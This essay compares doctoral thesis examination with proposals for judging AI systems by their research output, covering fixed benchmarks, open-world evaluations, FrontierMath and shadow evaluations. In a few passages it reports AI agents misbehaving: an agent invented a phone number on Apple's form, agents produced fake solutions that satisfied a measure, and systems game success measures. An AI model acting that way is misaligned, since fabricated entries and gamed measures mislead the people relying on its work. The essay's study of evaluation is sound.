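# Judging AI systems by the lasting value of their research, as a doctoral thesis is judged, instead of by fixed test scores

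## What a thesis examination judges and what a test score measures

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually compare them with fixed tests. In a fixed test, or static benchmark, every system attempts the same tasks and receives a numerical score under a fixed rule. Universities judge doctoral candidates on one substantial piece of research that takes several years. A few specialists read the result and decide whether it is good enough.

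Some researchers want to judge AI systems more like doctoral candidates. They would have a system produce an artifact, meaning a finished piece of work that others can inspect and use, such as a paper, a proof, a dataset or a software library. Experts would examine it, and its value would also depend on whether other people found it correct and useful over the following months and years. The idea has no standard version, and it combines expert examination with later reception, which universities judge separately.

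### How a fixed test works

GPQA Diamond is a typical fixed test. It has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", because the questions were meant to be ones a person could not answer just by searching the web. Vals AI, a company that runs such tests and publishes the results, explains in *GPQA Diamond* that the diamond set contains only questions that expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts got right.

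The tester sends the model a question with four options and asks it to reason step by step, then end with a fixed phrase naming one letter. A short program finds the letter and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so blind guessing earns about 25%. People with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Vals AI's table for September 1, 2026 with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions.

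A table like that is a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their scores on a fixed test. This test is saturated, meaning that the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. First and third place are about one and a half questions apart, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

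A different problem is contamination, in which test questions or answers are in a system's training data or available to it during the test, so a right answer may come from memory instead of skill. GPQA is public, so a developer who trains on large amounts of web text could include it by accident.

Even an uncontaminated test can mislead if it lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Davis (2018) explained why exams written for people are risky tests of AI. Exam writers ask about what students find hard. They leave out what everybody knows, such as that a watermelon will not fit into a sandwich bag, because a question that every candidate gets right is useless to them. This works for people because someone who has mastered the hard parts of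 physics nearly always knows the easy parts too. A machine may have learned the hard parts without the easy ones. Davis found that eight of the 75 questions in a sample physics exam drew on everyday knowledge, most of them only slightly.

Davis was writing about school exams and an earlier generation of AI, and a current model could handle his watermelon example. His reasoning still applies to graduate questions, because a person who can answer them has usually learned the habits of research over years in a laboratory or library, while a model that can answer them may not have learned those habits.

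### How universities examine a doctorate

In the UK the candidate submits a thesis, which has to make an original contribution to knowledge. New research can meet that standard, and so can an original application of existing knowledge. Length varies a great deal. A mathematics thesis may be short if it solves a long-standing problem, while in more discursive subjects 100,000 words is possible. Most examiners also want to see work good enough to publish after peer review, according to QAA's *Characteristics Statement Doctoral Degree* (2020). (QAA is the Quality Assurance Agency for UK Higher Education. It scheduled work on a new doctoral statement for the second half of 2026, as QAA's *What are Characteristics Statements?* announces.)

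The university appoints at least two examiners for their knowledge of the topic, usually one from its own staff and at least one from outside. Each reads the thesis and writes a separate report. They exchange reports, and good practice is for them to meet privately to plan their questions before they see the candidate.

The next stage is the oral examination, or viva, which is held in private in the UK. The examiners question the candidate, sometimes with an independent chair present. The supervisor may be allowed to watch but takes no active part in the decision. The candidate has to defend the research and show a deep understanding of the field. The viva also lets the examiners check that the candidate wrote the thesis and did the research it describes. Anyone examining AI work would want to check this too.

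Afterwards the examiners write a joint report with a recommendation, and a university committee makes the formal decision. The examiners can recommend a pass as the thesis stands, but they often ask for corrections. Universities commonly allow three to six months for minor corrections and six to twelve for major ones. The examiners can also require the candidate to revise and resubmit the thesis, or offer a lower degree such as an MPhil. Only a minority of candidates fail outright. A UK doctorate carries no grade, and the certificate does not mention any corrections.

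Doctoral examinations differ between countries. Australian universities have traditionally decided on the written thesis alone and held an oral examination only in unusual cases. In Scandinavia the defence is a public event at which the audience may ask questions. *A comparison of doctoral training in biomedicine and medicine* (Williams, Jones and colleagues, 2019) compares two British programmes with one in Norway and one in Sweden. The British thesis was typically a single text of 250 to 300 pages, while the Scandinavian one contained two or three papers or manuscripts with a summary of around 50 pages, and the student need not have done all the work personally. British academics complained that they could hardly tell what the student had contributed when each paper had several authors. Much the same complaint will arise whenever an AI system and its human operators produce a paper together.

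In Sweden, the committee withdraws after the defence and reports only its pass-or-fail votes, so Ahlberg (2016), in *Examiners' assessment criteria in dissertations and the learning outcomes of doctoral education*, had to survey examiners anonymously to learn what they thought. Almost all of the 166 who took part considered the scientific standard sufficiently strong or better.

These differences matter less than they might seem to. *What examiners do* (Golding, Sharmini and Lazarovitch, 2014), a review of the research, found that most examiners make up their minds from the written thesis before the oral examination, even where the oral counts. The decisive step is therefore each examiner's own reading of the thesis.

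### What examiners do when they read

For a long time, most research on thesis examination analysed examiners' written reports, which left out what happened before the examiners began writing. For *It's a PhD, not a Nobel Prize*, Mullins and Kiley (2002) instead interviewed 30 experienced examiners face to face. They counted examiners as experienced if they had examined the equivalent of at least five theses in the previous five years. All worked at Australian universities: 14 in science, nine in social science, four in the humanities and three in mathematics or engineering. Examiners tended to begin with generalities, so the interviewers pressed them for examples, and afterwards sent each examiner a summary to confirm.

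Mullins and Kiley took their interviewees' answers at face value. This limits the study, because people do not always know what sways them, as several interviewees admitted. The researchers also suspected that some answers about the influence of the student's supervisor or department were not entirely frank.

Most of the examiners spent the equivalent of three or four full days on a thesis, spread over two or three weeks and often at night or on weekends. They typically looked at the abstract, introduction, conclusion and references to get a sense of the work, then read from cover to cover taking notes, and then went back to check their criticisms. They expected the thesis to pass. Together they had examined more than 300 theses and reported ten failures.

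The examiners formed an opinion early, usually by the end of the second or third chapter and often based on the literature review. The opinion could change, but it affected how they read the rest. They relaxed after a good start and looked for faults after a poor one. Typing errors and wrong references were especially damaging, because examiners took sloppy text as a sign of sloppy research. One scientist described having to work hard to keep irritation at such errors out of the final judgement. The inference from sloppy text to sloppy research is reasonable for a student's thesis but much weaker for a language model's work, because a model can produce clean spelling and tidy references even when its analysis is poor.

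Only a third of the examiners considered the university's criteria when judging a thesis. The rest relied on their own sense of the standard in the field. They wanted a well-structured argument, some originality and evidence that the student had done what the introduction promised. They also expected a certain amount of material, which in the sciences often meant enough for two to four good journal articles. One interviewee, whose remark gave the article its title, described a PhD as "three years of solid work, not a Nobel Prize". Examiners, especially the scientists, used artistic terms such as elegance and creativity to describe outstanding theses.

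Mullins and Kiley concluded that examiners judge a thesis as a whole, and that one could not mark each quality out of ten and add up the results. Newer evidence from bachelor's and master's theses is consistent with this. In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 supervisors how much weight each of 35 criteria deserved and built the answers into an AI marking system. They ran it on 80 theses that human supervisors had already marked. With the original weights, the system's chapter marks differed from the supervisors' by 11.18% on average. The best set of new weights reduced the difference only to 10.85%, while two supervisors marking the same thesis differed by 4.44%. The system may have judged the individual criteria badly, so this doesn't prove that good judgement can't be written down, but it suggests that a better formula for adding up the marks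 would not be enough to match the supervisors.

Measuring how often examiners agree takes more evidence than interviews with 30 people. Golding and colleagues drew on 30 articles covering some 3,500 examiner reports on roughly 1,300 theses. The highest agreement rate they cite is 96%, from a study of 804 theses. However, that study counted a disagreement only when one examiner would accept the thesis with minor revisions at most and another wanted it resubmitted or failed. High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly all examiners lean towards a pass, and fewer than 1% recommend failure. Studies that counted any difference in recommendation found more disagreement.

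The failure rate is also low because theses are screened and improved before they reach the examiners. Supervisors have worked on them with the students for years, and progress reviews have stopped some weak projects. Mullins and Kiley add that supervisors are unlikely to send a poor thesis to a prominent examiner. An artifact from an AI system has had no such supervision or review unless the organisers of the evaluation provide it. Without it, an examiner who presumes, as usual, that the work will pass would be assuming supervision that never took place.

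### What "PhD-level" means when a test score supports it

When OpenAI introduced its model o1 in September 2024, it said the model exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. The company had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the test's diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question. The human figure evidently depends on who is recruited, since Artificial Analysis gives 65%. OpenAI wrote that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

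The label soon grew broader. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert in any topic. In the blog post *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow took "PhD-level" to mean able to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programmes test this partway through, in an oral exam on a list of papers the student has read. Fortnow tried GPT-5 on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and thought it would probably have passed such an exam.

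Fortnow then pointed out that passing such an exam does not earn anyone a doctorate, which requires significant original research. In September 2025, Fortnow had seen few examples of a language model making real progress on an open question. AI systems have since proved original theorems, but the distinction between passing an exam and doing research still holds. GPQA tests whether a system can answer exam questions, and Fortnow's oral exam would test whether it can discuss somebody else's paper. Neither tests whether it can do original research. One commenter on the post proposed calling a system PhD-level if someone can direct it to write a thesis, even a modest one, with results that a respectable mathematics journal would publish. Nobody can check this with an answer key, because writing a thesis is an open-ended task and judging the result takes expertise.

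### The examination and the later record

Examiners finish quickly by the standards of research. They do the three or four days of reading within a few weeks. Slower committee systems also have time limits, and the University of Oslo's *Guidelines for evaluation of PhD dissertations at the Faculty of Social Sciences* allow three months for the recommendation. By then hardly anyone else has read the thesis, let alone built on it, so an examiner who calls it publishable is making a prediction.

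In a thesis examination, experts judge an open-ended piece of work soon after it is finished. Evidence of its lasting value comes later, as other researchers cite the work or ignore it, reuse its data and methods, or find a mistake that refutes it. Some conferences give test-of-time awards to papers that have proved important a decade or so after publication. None of this is part of the examination, and a university does not take back a doctorate because nobody cited the thesis. Judging AI research by its lasting value "as a thesis is judged" would therefore require both an examination and a later assessment of whether the work proved correct and useful, which doctoral examiners never make.

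The article by Mullins and Kiley is a fair example. The journal's referees had to judge it in 2002 by reading it. They could not know that the Australian National University's record for it would one day list 237 citations, or that Golding and colleagues would still rely on it twelve years later. Later work also changed how the article should be read. Its interviewees had been almost unanimous that doubtful theses should never go to inexperienced examiners, whom they thought too harsh. Kiley and Mullins (2004), in *Examining the examiners*, then interviewed novices, and Golding and colleagues cite that study for the conclusion that examiners' practice is broadly consistent whatever their experience. The referees could not have settled this point in 2002, however carefully they read, because the evidence did not exist yet.

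### Where the analogy strains

Mullins and Kiley asked their interviewees whether they were examining a thesis or a student. All those in the humanities said they were examining the text. All those in mathematics and engineering, and most of those in the sciences and social sciences, thought it useful to question the student wherever the text was unclear. Mullins and Kiley took this to mean that those interviewees were judging the person's potential. In Norway, the University of Bergen's *Routines for the assessment of the PhD thesis* (2021) describe a doctoral thesis as "a certificate of scientific research competence", which makes it evidence about a person who will go on to have a career.

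An AI evaluation is meant to describe a system, and testers can give that system the same assignment twenty times to find out whether one good paper was luck. A university cannot do this with a doctoral candidate. But testers also have to say exactly what they ran, because a model's performance depends partly on its scaffold, the software that provides its tools, memory and instructions. A verdict reached with one scaffold may not hold with another.

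AI systems are also replaced quickly. A little over a year after the release of GPT-5, Vals AI's table already lists five later versions, from GPT 5.1 to GPT-5.6. If a paper by one of these models needs five years to show its worth, hardly anyone will still be using the model when the paper is judged. The judgment will still apply to the paper, since a correct proof stays correct after the model that wrote it is retired. How far it applies to the systems then on sale depends on how much they resemble the old one.

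A UK doctorate is also pass or fail, so examiners award the same degree for an excellent thesis and an adequate one, even when they can tell the difference. Someone choosing between two AI systems needs to know which is better, so an evaluation based on the thesis examination has to add a way of comparing the work.

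## The proposals for judging AI by the work it produces

None of the main proposals for judging AI by its work takes the doctoral thesis as its model. The closest is the blog commenter's idea of using a thesis as the mark of a PhD-level system. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses the thesis at length, but it is about human students. It argues that a proven original theorem can no longer be the main value of a mathematics dissertation. The theorems would stay, but the dissertation would also need a clear intellectual narrative, and the oral defence would count for more than it often does now. The article also takes up Glickenstein's suggestion that students who used AI should be able to explain what they used, what they checked or threw out, and why the final mathematics is correct. The same questions would help an evaluator work out how much of an AI system's paper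 came from the system and how much from the people running it.

The proposals that do concern AI systems differ in what the system produces, who judges it, by what standard and when.

### Using judges who already exist

Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 Burnham argued that the usual way of designing reasoning tests had stopped working. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the tasks in such tests are text-only, the answers are easy to grade, each problem takes an expert no more than several hours, and experts outperform AI. Designers of new tests would have to give up at least one of these properties.

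Without easy grading, people have to judge the results, and Burnham would use the people who already judge human work. A system could try to win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. The usual reviewers or jury would apply their usual standard and decide on the venue's normal schedule.

Burnham cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which secondary-school students write proofs, as a precedent. The official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. On a podcast by Epoch AI, Burnham said that Google's solutions were submitted anonymously. Two judges mark each Olympiad solution, starting from a detailed rubric that they revise as unexpected answers come in.

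But Olympiad proofs are easier to judge than conference papers. The problems have known solutions, so the judges know what a correct proof has to establish. Referees of a research paper have no model solution and must also decide whether the result matters.

Referees are scarce too. Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, suggested on the podcast that AI companies could pay reviewers to spend perhaps 5 or 10% of their reviewing time on AI papers. Some restriction on submissions would keep machine-written papers from flooding the conferences. Evaluation would also become slower. Anyone can run a fixed test on a small company's new model as soon as it comes out, but a conference decision takes longer. Burnham thinks the delay is acceptable. He imagines repeating case studies about every four months, beginning with tasks that AI plainly cannot do, so that a jump in ability will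 be visible when it comes. In August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) named as a favourite example a real café owned and run by an AI agent, which is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser.

Existing judges can also come from outside contests. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. In all these cases, the judges give their verdict early, as thesis examiners do.

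### Open-world evaluations

By early 2026 several laboratories and independent researchers had given agents large, realistic projects and reported how they went. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) named these experiments "open-world evaluations" and tried to make them more rigorous. An agent attempts a long, realistic task a few times, often only once, and people analyse in depth what it did instead of leaving the scoring to a program.

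Kapoor and colleagues think that fixed tests can overstate an agent's ability, because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on. They think the tests can also understate it, because an agent may fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a web page's check for human users. A person can step in and clear that obstacle in a single run, but doing so across hundreds of test tasks is impractical. Kapoor and colleagues want to find the most an agent can achieve under good conditions, as an early warning of what may soon be common.

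A typical open-world evaluation happens in a real setting, consists of one task or a handful, and would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and evaluators judge it mainly from its logs. The definition is deliberately loose, so no single feature is decisive. The article's survey includes a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote in a closed test environment, because the project had most of the other features.

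That compiler also shows how hard such work is to judge. (A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run.) It cost about $20,000, passed 99% of a demanding set of tests, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. One user reported that it would not compile "hello world", the traditional first program. Enthusiasts compared the compiler with what AI could do before, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would deliver.

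An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet company, used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, in about a week for around $1,100. The engineer reported that the new version covered 94% of the original's functions. Readers then found security limitations and pointed out that the project had relied heavily on existing tests and tools. In both cases, some of the most useful evidence about the software came after release, from people who had no part in the evaluation, and nobody had planned to collect it.

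The other eight cases are varied. In one, Claude played a Pokémon game and got stuck in one place for about 80 hours. In another, agents left alone to train a neural network to work like a general-purpose computer produced fake solutions that satisfied the measure, and Claude succeeded only with human guidance. Costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to difficulty. Often the only account came from the people who ran the experiment. For instance, an OpenAI employee described how an agent worked for 25 hours and wrote 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, but the employee's account included little analysis of the tool.

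Kapoor and colleagues started their own series of experiments, called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). The first task was to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the chores around it, such as certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The task counted as a success if the app was published, and they also counted how often a person had to help.

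They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a scaffold suited to long tasks, and rehearsed twice without submitting anything. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, fill in the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way of checking, unprompted, and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

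People had to step in five times, four because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details it had already received. According to the logs, the agent also put an invented phone number on Apple's form. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to make up the number.

Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing and its picture in the App Store had obvious formatting errors. An app review is much less demanding than a best-paper jury, but the approval points to a risk in Burnham's proposal. Acceptance is only as informative as the reviewers' standard, so anyone who judges an AI system by it needs to know what the reviewers look for.

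Open-world evaluations cannot rank systems well, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do, and one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues concede this and suggest reporting success rates over many attempts, or per dollar, where that is affordable. They also recommend that evaluators state exactly which ability they are measuring, rehearse the run, monitor it, record every human intervention, publish the logs and report the cost. Almost every earlier case they surveyed lacked something important, such as public logs or a record of who helped and when. Their advice would make an evaluation much easier to check, but it does not include returning to the artifact a year later to see whether anyone uses it.

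### Unsolved problems that a program can check

Epoch AI has also built a test that drops a different assumption of older tests, that human experts do better than AI. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It began in early 2026 with the 14 problems described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* and had 50 by the end of July. A program can score the result for every problem without human judgement.

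This is possible because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a group called M23. No known method could find one when the collection opened, but a computer can quickly test any candidate. Other problems ask for an algorithm that works for every whole number. The checking program runs the algorithm on large numbers for which nobody knows the answer. Passing this test is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but not a proof.

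The program cannot measure how much a solution matters, so the mathematician who contributes each problem rates its importance beforehand, on a scale that runs from "moderately interesting" through "solid result" and "major advance" to "breakthrough". Contributors also estimate how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. The shortest estimate is one to four weeks and the longest is three to ten years, though the contributors warned that these guesses may be little better than noise. Unlike doctoral examiners, these mathematicians rate the work before it exists, so a system's developers cannot inflate the importance of a result afterwards.

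Some of the advance ratings have not lasted. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had rated it moderately interesting and expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It also dropped a problem about knots that had served as its example of a breakthrough, because the checking program would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on the editorial board, told Epoch AI that tastes differ widely, even within the board, and that one can realistically hope only for problems that interest at least some mathematicians.

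People also had to decide who deserved the credit. When a team solved the M23 problem in August with the help of AI, one member said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and machine contributions. Epoch AI recorded the problem as solved by humans. A day later it provisionally credited AI with solving a different problem, which an Anthropic researcher had attributed to three people and Claude. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone. Automatic checking does not help solve this problem of credit, which British academics also faced with theses made up of co-authored papers.

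FrontierMath: Open Problems is a fixed collection of unsolved problems that shows AI's failures alongside its successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) points out that a list of impressive results reveals little about how common they are unless readers also know how many worthwhile problems AI failed to solve. Epoch AI gives each model it tests four attempts per problem, and a mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts. The collection does not produce a score for comparing systems, because any later system can look up a published solution and Epoch AI therefore retires the problem.

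*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then introduced a version that does allow comparison. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Systems have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They work alone and have $300 to spend on each problem. Of the five systems in the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The result is again a leaderboard score, although each solved problem is also new mathematics.

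FrontierMath: Open Problems is limited to problems whose solutions a program can check. A program can test a polynomial but not a new theory, so, as Epoch AI acknowledges, the problems tend to be concrete. If AI is especially good at concrete problems, success on them may be weak evidence of its ability in the rest of mathematics, let alone in history or law.

### Repeating a discovery that history has already judged

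In May 2026, five researchers proposed the Einstein Test, which asks whether an AI system can reach a famous scientific breakthrough from what people knew before it. For special relativity, the system would get the physics available before 1905 and the problems physicists could not solve then.

The developers first submit the system's design and training procedure. An expert committee then picks a breakthrough without telling the developers and assembles the knowledge that came before it. The system may train only on this material. The testers explain the open problem without hinting at the facts that later turned out to be crucial. Other experts act as research assistants and supply the results of any experiment that was possible at the time. If the system requests an experiment that was not possible then, it can design its own apparatus, and the experts must arrange for the experiment to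 be done. The test ends when the system offers an answer or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The test avoids the long wait for a verdict because relativity's importance is already established. The experts also have an easier job than doctoral examiners because they can compare the answer with a known result.

The obvious difficulty is contamination, because modern web text includes explanations of relativity. Developers would have to train a new model on old texts alone, and the results for that model and its training method might not apply to the models people use. The proposers accept that keeping later knowledge out would be a serious challenge. They also leave open how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce, how long it would have and how to choose the experts.

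A bigger limitation is that somebody has already solved every task, while a working scientist also has to choose a question without knowing whether it leads anywhere. The proposers describe a second version in which a system would have all current knowledge and try to make a new breakthrough. They expect this version to take far more time and money. It would need expert judgement and patience, but they do not say who would recognise the breakthrough, or how.

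### A formal definition of open-ended work

All these proposals judge one piece of work or one problem at a time. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, look instead at everything a system produces over time. They call a system open-ended if its artifacts are novel and learnable to an observer.

Suppose the system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. An observer who has seen everything up to time $t$ tries to predict a later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. The system is novel if

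$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

This means that if the observer stops learning at time $t$, then whichever later artifact one picks, an even less predictable one will follow. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

That is, the more of the earlier work the observer has seen, the better the observer predicts any given later artifact.

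A mathematician who has read a system's first ten papers might predict the eleventh with an average loss of 2 and the twentieth with an average loss of 5, so the work is becoming more surprising. If reading the next five papers lowers the loss for the twentieth from 5 to 3, those five were worth reading.

A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because a viewer soon learns how the noise behaves and then has nothing new to learn. Switching to an unrelated kind of noise every so often would make it surprising again, but the earlier channels would not help anyone predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. In the article's example, a student of aerospace engineering can learn from a series of new aircraft designs, a mouse cannot understand them, and an alien with far greater knowledge finds nothing new in them.

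The observer also has limited time to watch. Hughes and colleagues call AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world, open-ended over one month. It kept surprising human observers for about a month of training, and then the novelty levelled off. Anyone claiming that a system does open-ended research would likewise need to specify a period.

The definition is inadequate as a standard for research because neither inequality requires the work to be true or useful. A system could satisfy it by publishing a series of false proofs, each stranger than the last and each easier to anticipate for someone who had read the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues account for value through the choice of observer and of what the observer tries to predict, and they give human observers priority because the aim is work that people value. The definition is also hard to apply, because the averages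 would require several identical copies of the system and no finite record can prove that the system will never stop producing surprises.

### The argument against fixed objectives

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley go further and doubt that aiming at a fixed score is a good way to reach ambitious goals at all.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, worked with evolutionary algorithms, which vary a set of candidate solutions and keep those that score best. The steps that lead to a difficult goal often look like steps away from it. Lehman and Stanley compare this problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers further in, which a score for progress towards freedom would penalise. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims that the more ambitious the goal, the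 less useful a rising score is as a guide to reaching it.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and searches for behaviour it has not produced before. They tried it on a simulated robot in a maze designed to mislead, and on a simulated two-legged walker. In the maze, novelty search found the way out in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded progress towards the exit. The walkers it produced also went significantly further. In their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to human achievement. One of their examples is Elvis Presley's signature sound, which came from playing around in the studio. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies the idea to current systems, which often learn to satisfy a measure of success in ways that defeat its purpose. The article suggests that if every measure has this weakness, a better measure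 may not solve the problem.

Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is not a panacea, and later work on the same mazes supports this. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) found that novelty search was three to four times as effective when people helped select promising candidates as it was alone. This is some evidence for human judgement, though only in a simulated maze. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) questions the distinction between searching for novelty and pursuing a goal. It describes novelty search for path planning as essentially a variant of a classic algorithm that does pursue a goal.

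Lehman and Stanley also relied on fixed objectives to decide which method had won, counting attempts to reach the exit and measuring how far the walkers went. Their results show that a score can be a good measure even when it is a poor guide. The argument therefore has little force against a fixed test run once, on a finished system whose developers never aimed at it. But developers do aim at tests, and once a test is well known, it is hard to keep it from guiding their work as well as measuring the result.

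### Research whose value appears late

Lehman also helped write a 2026 position paper about what fixed tests do to a whole field (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, *Position*). The paper borrows the term exaptation from biology, where it means that a trait which evolved for one purpose later becomes important for another, as when bones from the jaw became part of the mammalian ear. Research ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if they survive the years in which they seem useless.

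Two of their examples are theses. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the method used to train modern neural networks, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa. The thesis, written in Finnish, was about rounding errors and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied such techniques to training neural networks in a 1974 doctoral thesis while trying to forecast politics. The method became popular in machine learning only in 1986. Linnainmaa's examiners could check his mathematics but could not have foreseen how it would be used.

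Lotfi and colleagues want to keep fixed tests but make them less dominant. A conference could rank papers separately by several standards, such as novelty and test scores, and accept the best from each ranking. It could choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal quality. Strong disagreement between reviewers would prompt a closer look at a paper instead of counting against it. They also propose long-term funding, and protected venues for work that can't be compared on a common scale. To address the worry that this would shelter bad research, they propose supporting work for a limited period and then checking what it produced. They do not say how long the period should be or what the check should measure.

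The historical cases that Lotfi and colleagues use all ended in success, so the cases cannot show how much neglected work deserved its neglect. They admit that they cannot identify the ideas that were abandoned because of fixed tests. They compare this to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison justifies keeping some diversity of ideas but doesn't show how much. Their proposals are about papers by human researchers. Applying them to an AI system would mean judging its work by more than one standard and returning to it later.

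### Judgement, delay or both

A later check doesn't require expert judgement. *Proof of Time*, for example, asks models to forecast outcomes such as citations and awards, and scores the forecasts when the outcomes are known. Of the proposals in the table, only the one by Lotfi and colleagues plans for both expert judgement and a later check.

| Proposal | What is produced | Who judges, and by what standard | When | Open-ended judgement | Delay |
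|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing venues (Epoch AI) | A paper, article or story | The venue's reviewers or jury, by their standard for human work | At the venue's usual decision | Yes | No |
| Open-world evaluations (Kapoor and colleagues) | Software or another real-world result | Researchers who study the logs and the result, against a stated ability | Soon after the run | Yes | No |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems (Epoch AI) | An answer to an unsolved problem | A program, then a mathematician; contributors rate importance in advance | Soon after submission | In part | Not planned |
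| Einstein Test, historical version | A scientific theory | Experts, by comparison with the historical discovery | At the end of the run | Little | Yes, but already past |
| Protected research (Lotfi and colleagues) | Papers by human researchers | Reviewers, under several standards | At review and after a limited period | Yes | Yes |
| *Proof of Time* | Forecasts about research | Comparison with what happened | When the outcomes are known | No | Yes |

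## Setting the assignment: a worked case

Before anyone can judge an AI system's work, the organisers have to decide what to ask for. They choose how open the question is, how to keep the answer from the agent, how much the agent may spend, and when people may help it. They also need to know whether they will be judging the finished work, how the agent produced it, or the system in general.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) documents all of these choices for two shadow evaluations. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the iPhone-app experiment, took the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked an agent to write a paper on each question worthy of the conference. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers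 would.

### How open to leave the question

The first question, labelled Personas, was about the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agent had to find out whether such a persona can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Its brief was to provide a method of shifting a trait, evidence on whether traits can be combined independently, and a test on some behaviour the agent had not trained for.

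The second question, called TabPFN, was about models that make predictions from tables of data after reading some labelled examples. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

The original authors wrote the questions and were supposed to avoid hinting at promising approaches, but the TabPFN brief comes close to doing so. It lists four special features of these models and says that a detector which ignores them is "leaving signal on the table". The agent tested several signals based on these features, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of this kind would. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, rejected that conclusion as far too sweeping but agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried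 do not work. The brief may therefore have steered the agent towards signals that don't work.

The assignment also required a paper, and the agent could not report instead that there was nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the agent to write up a negative result.

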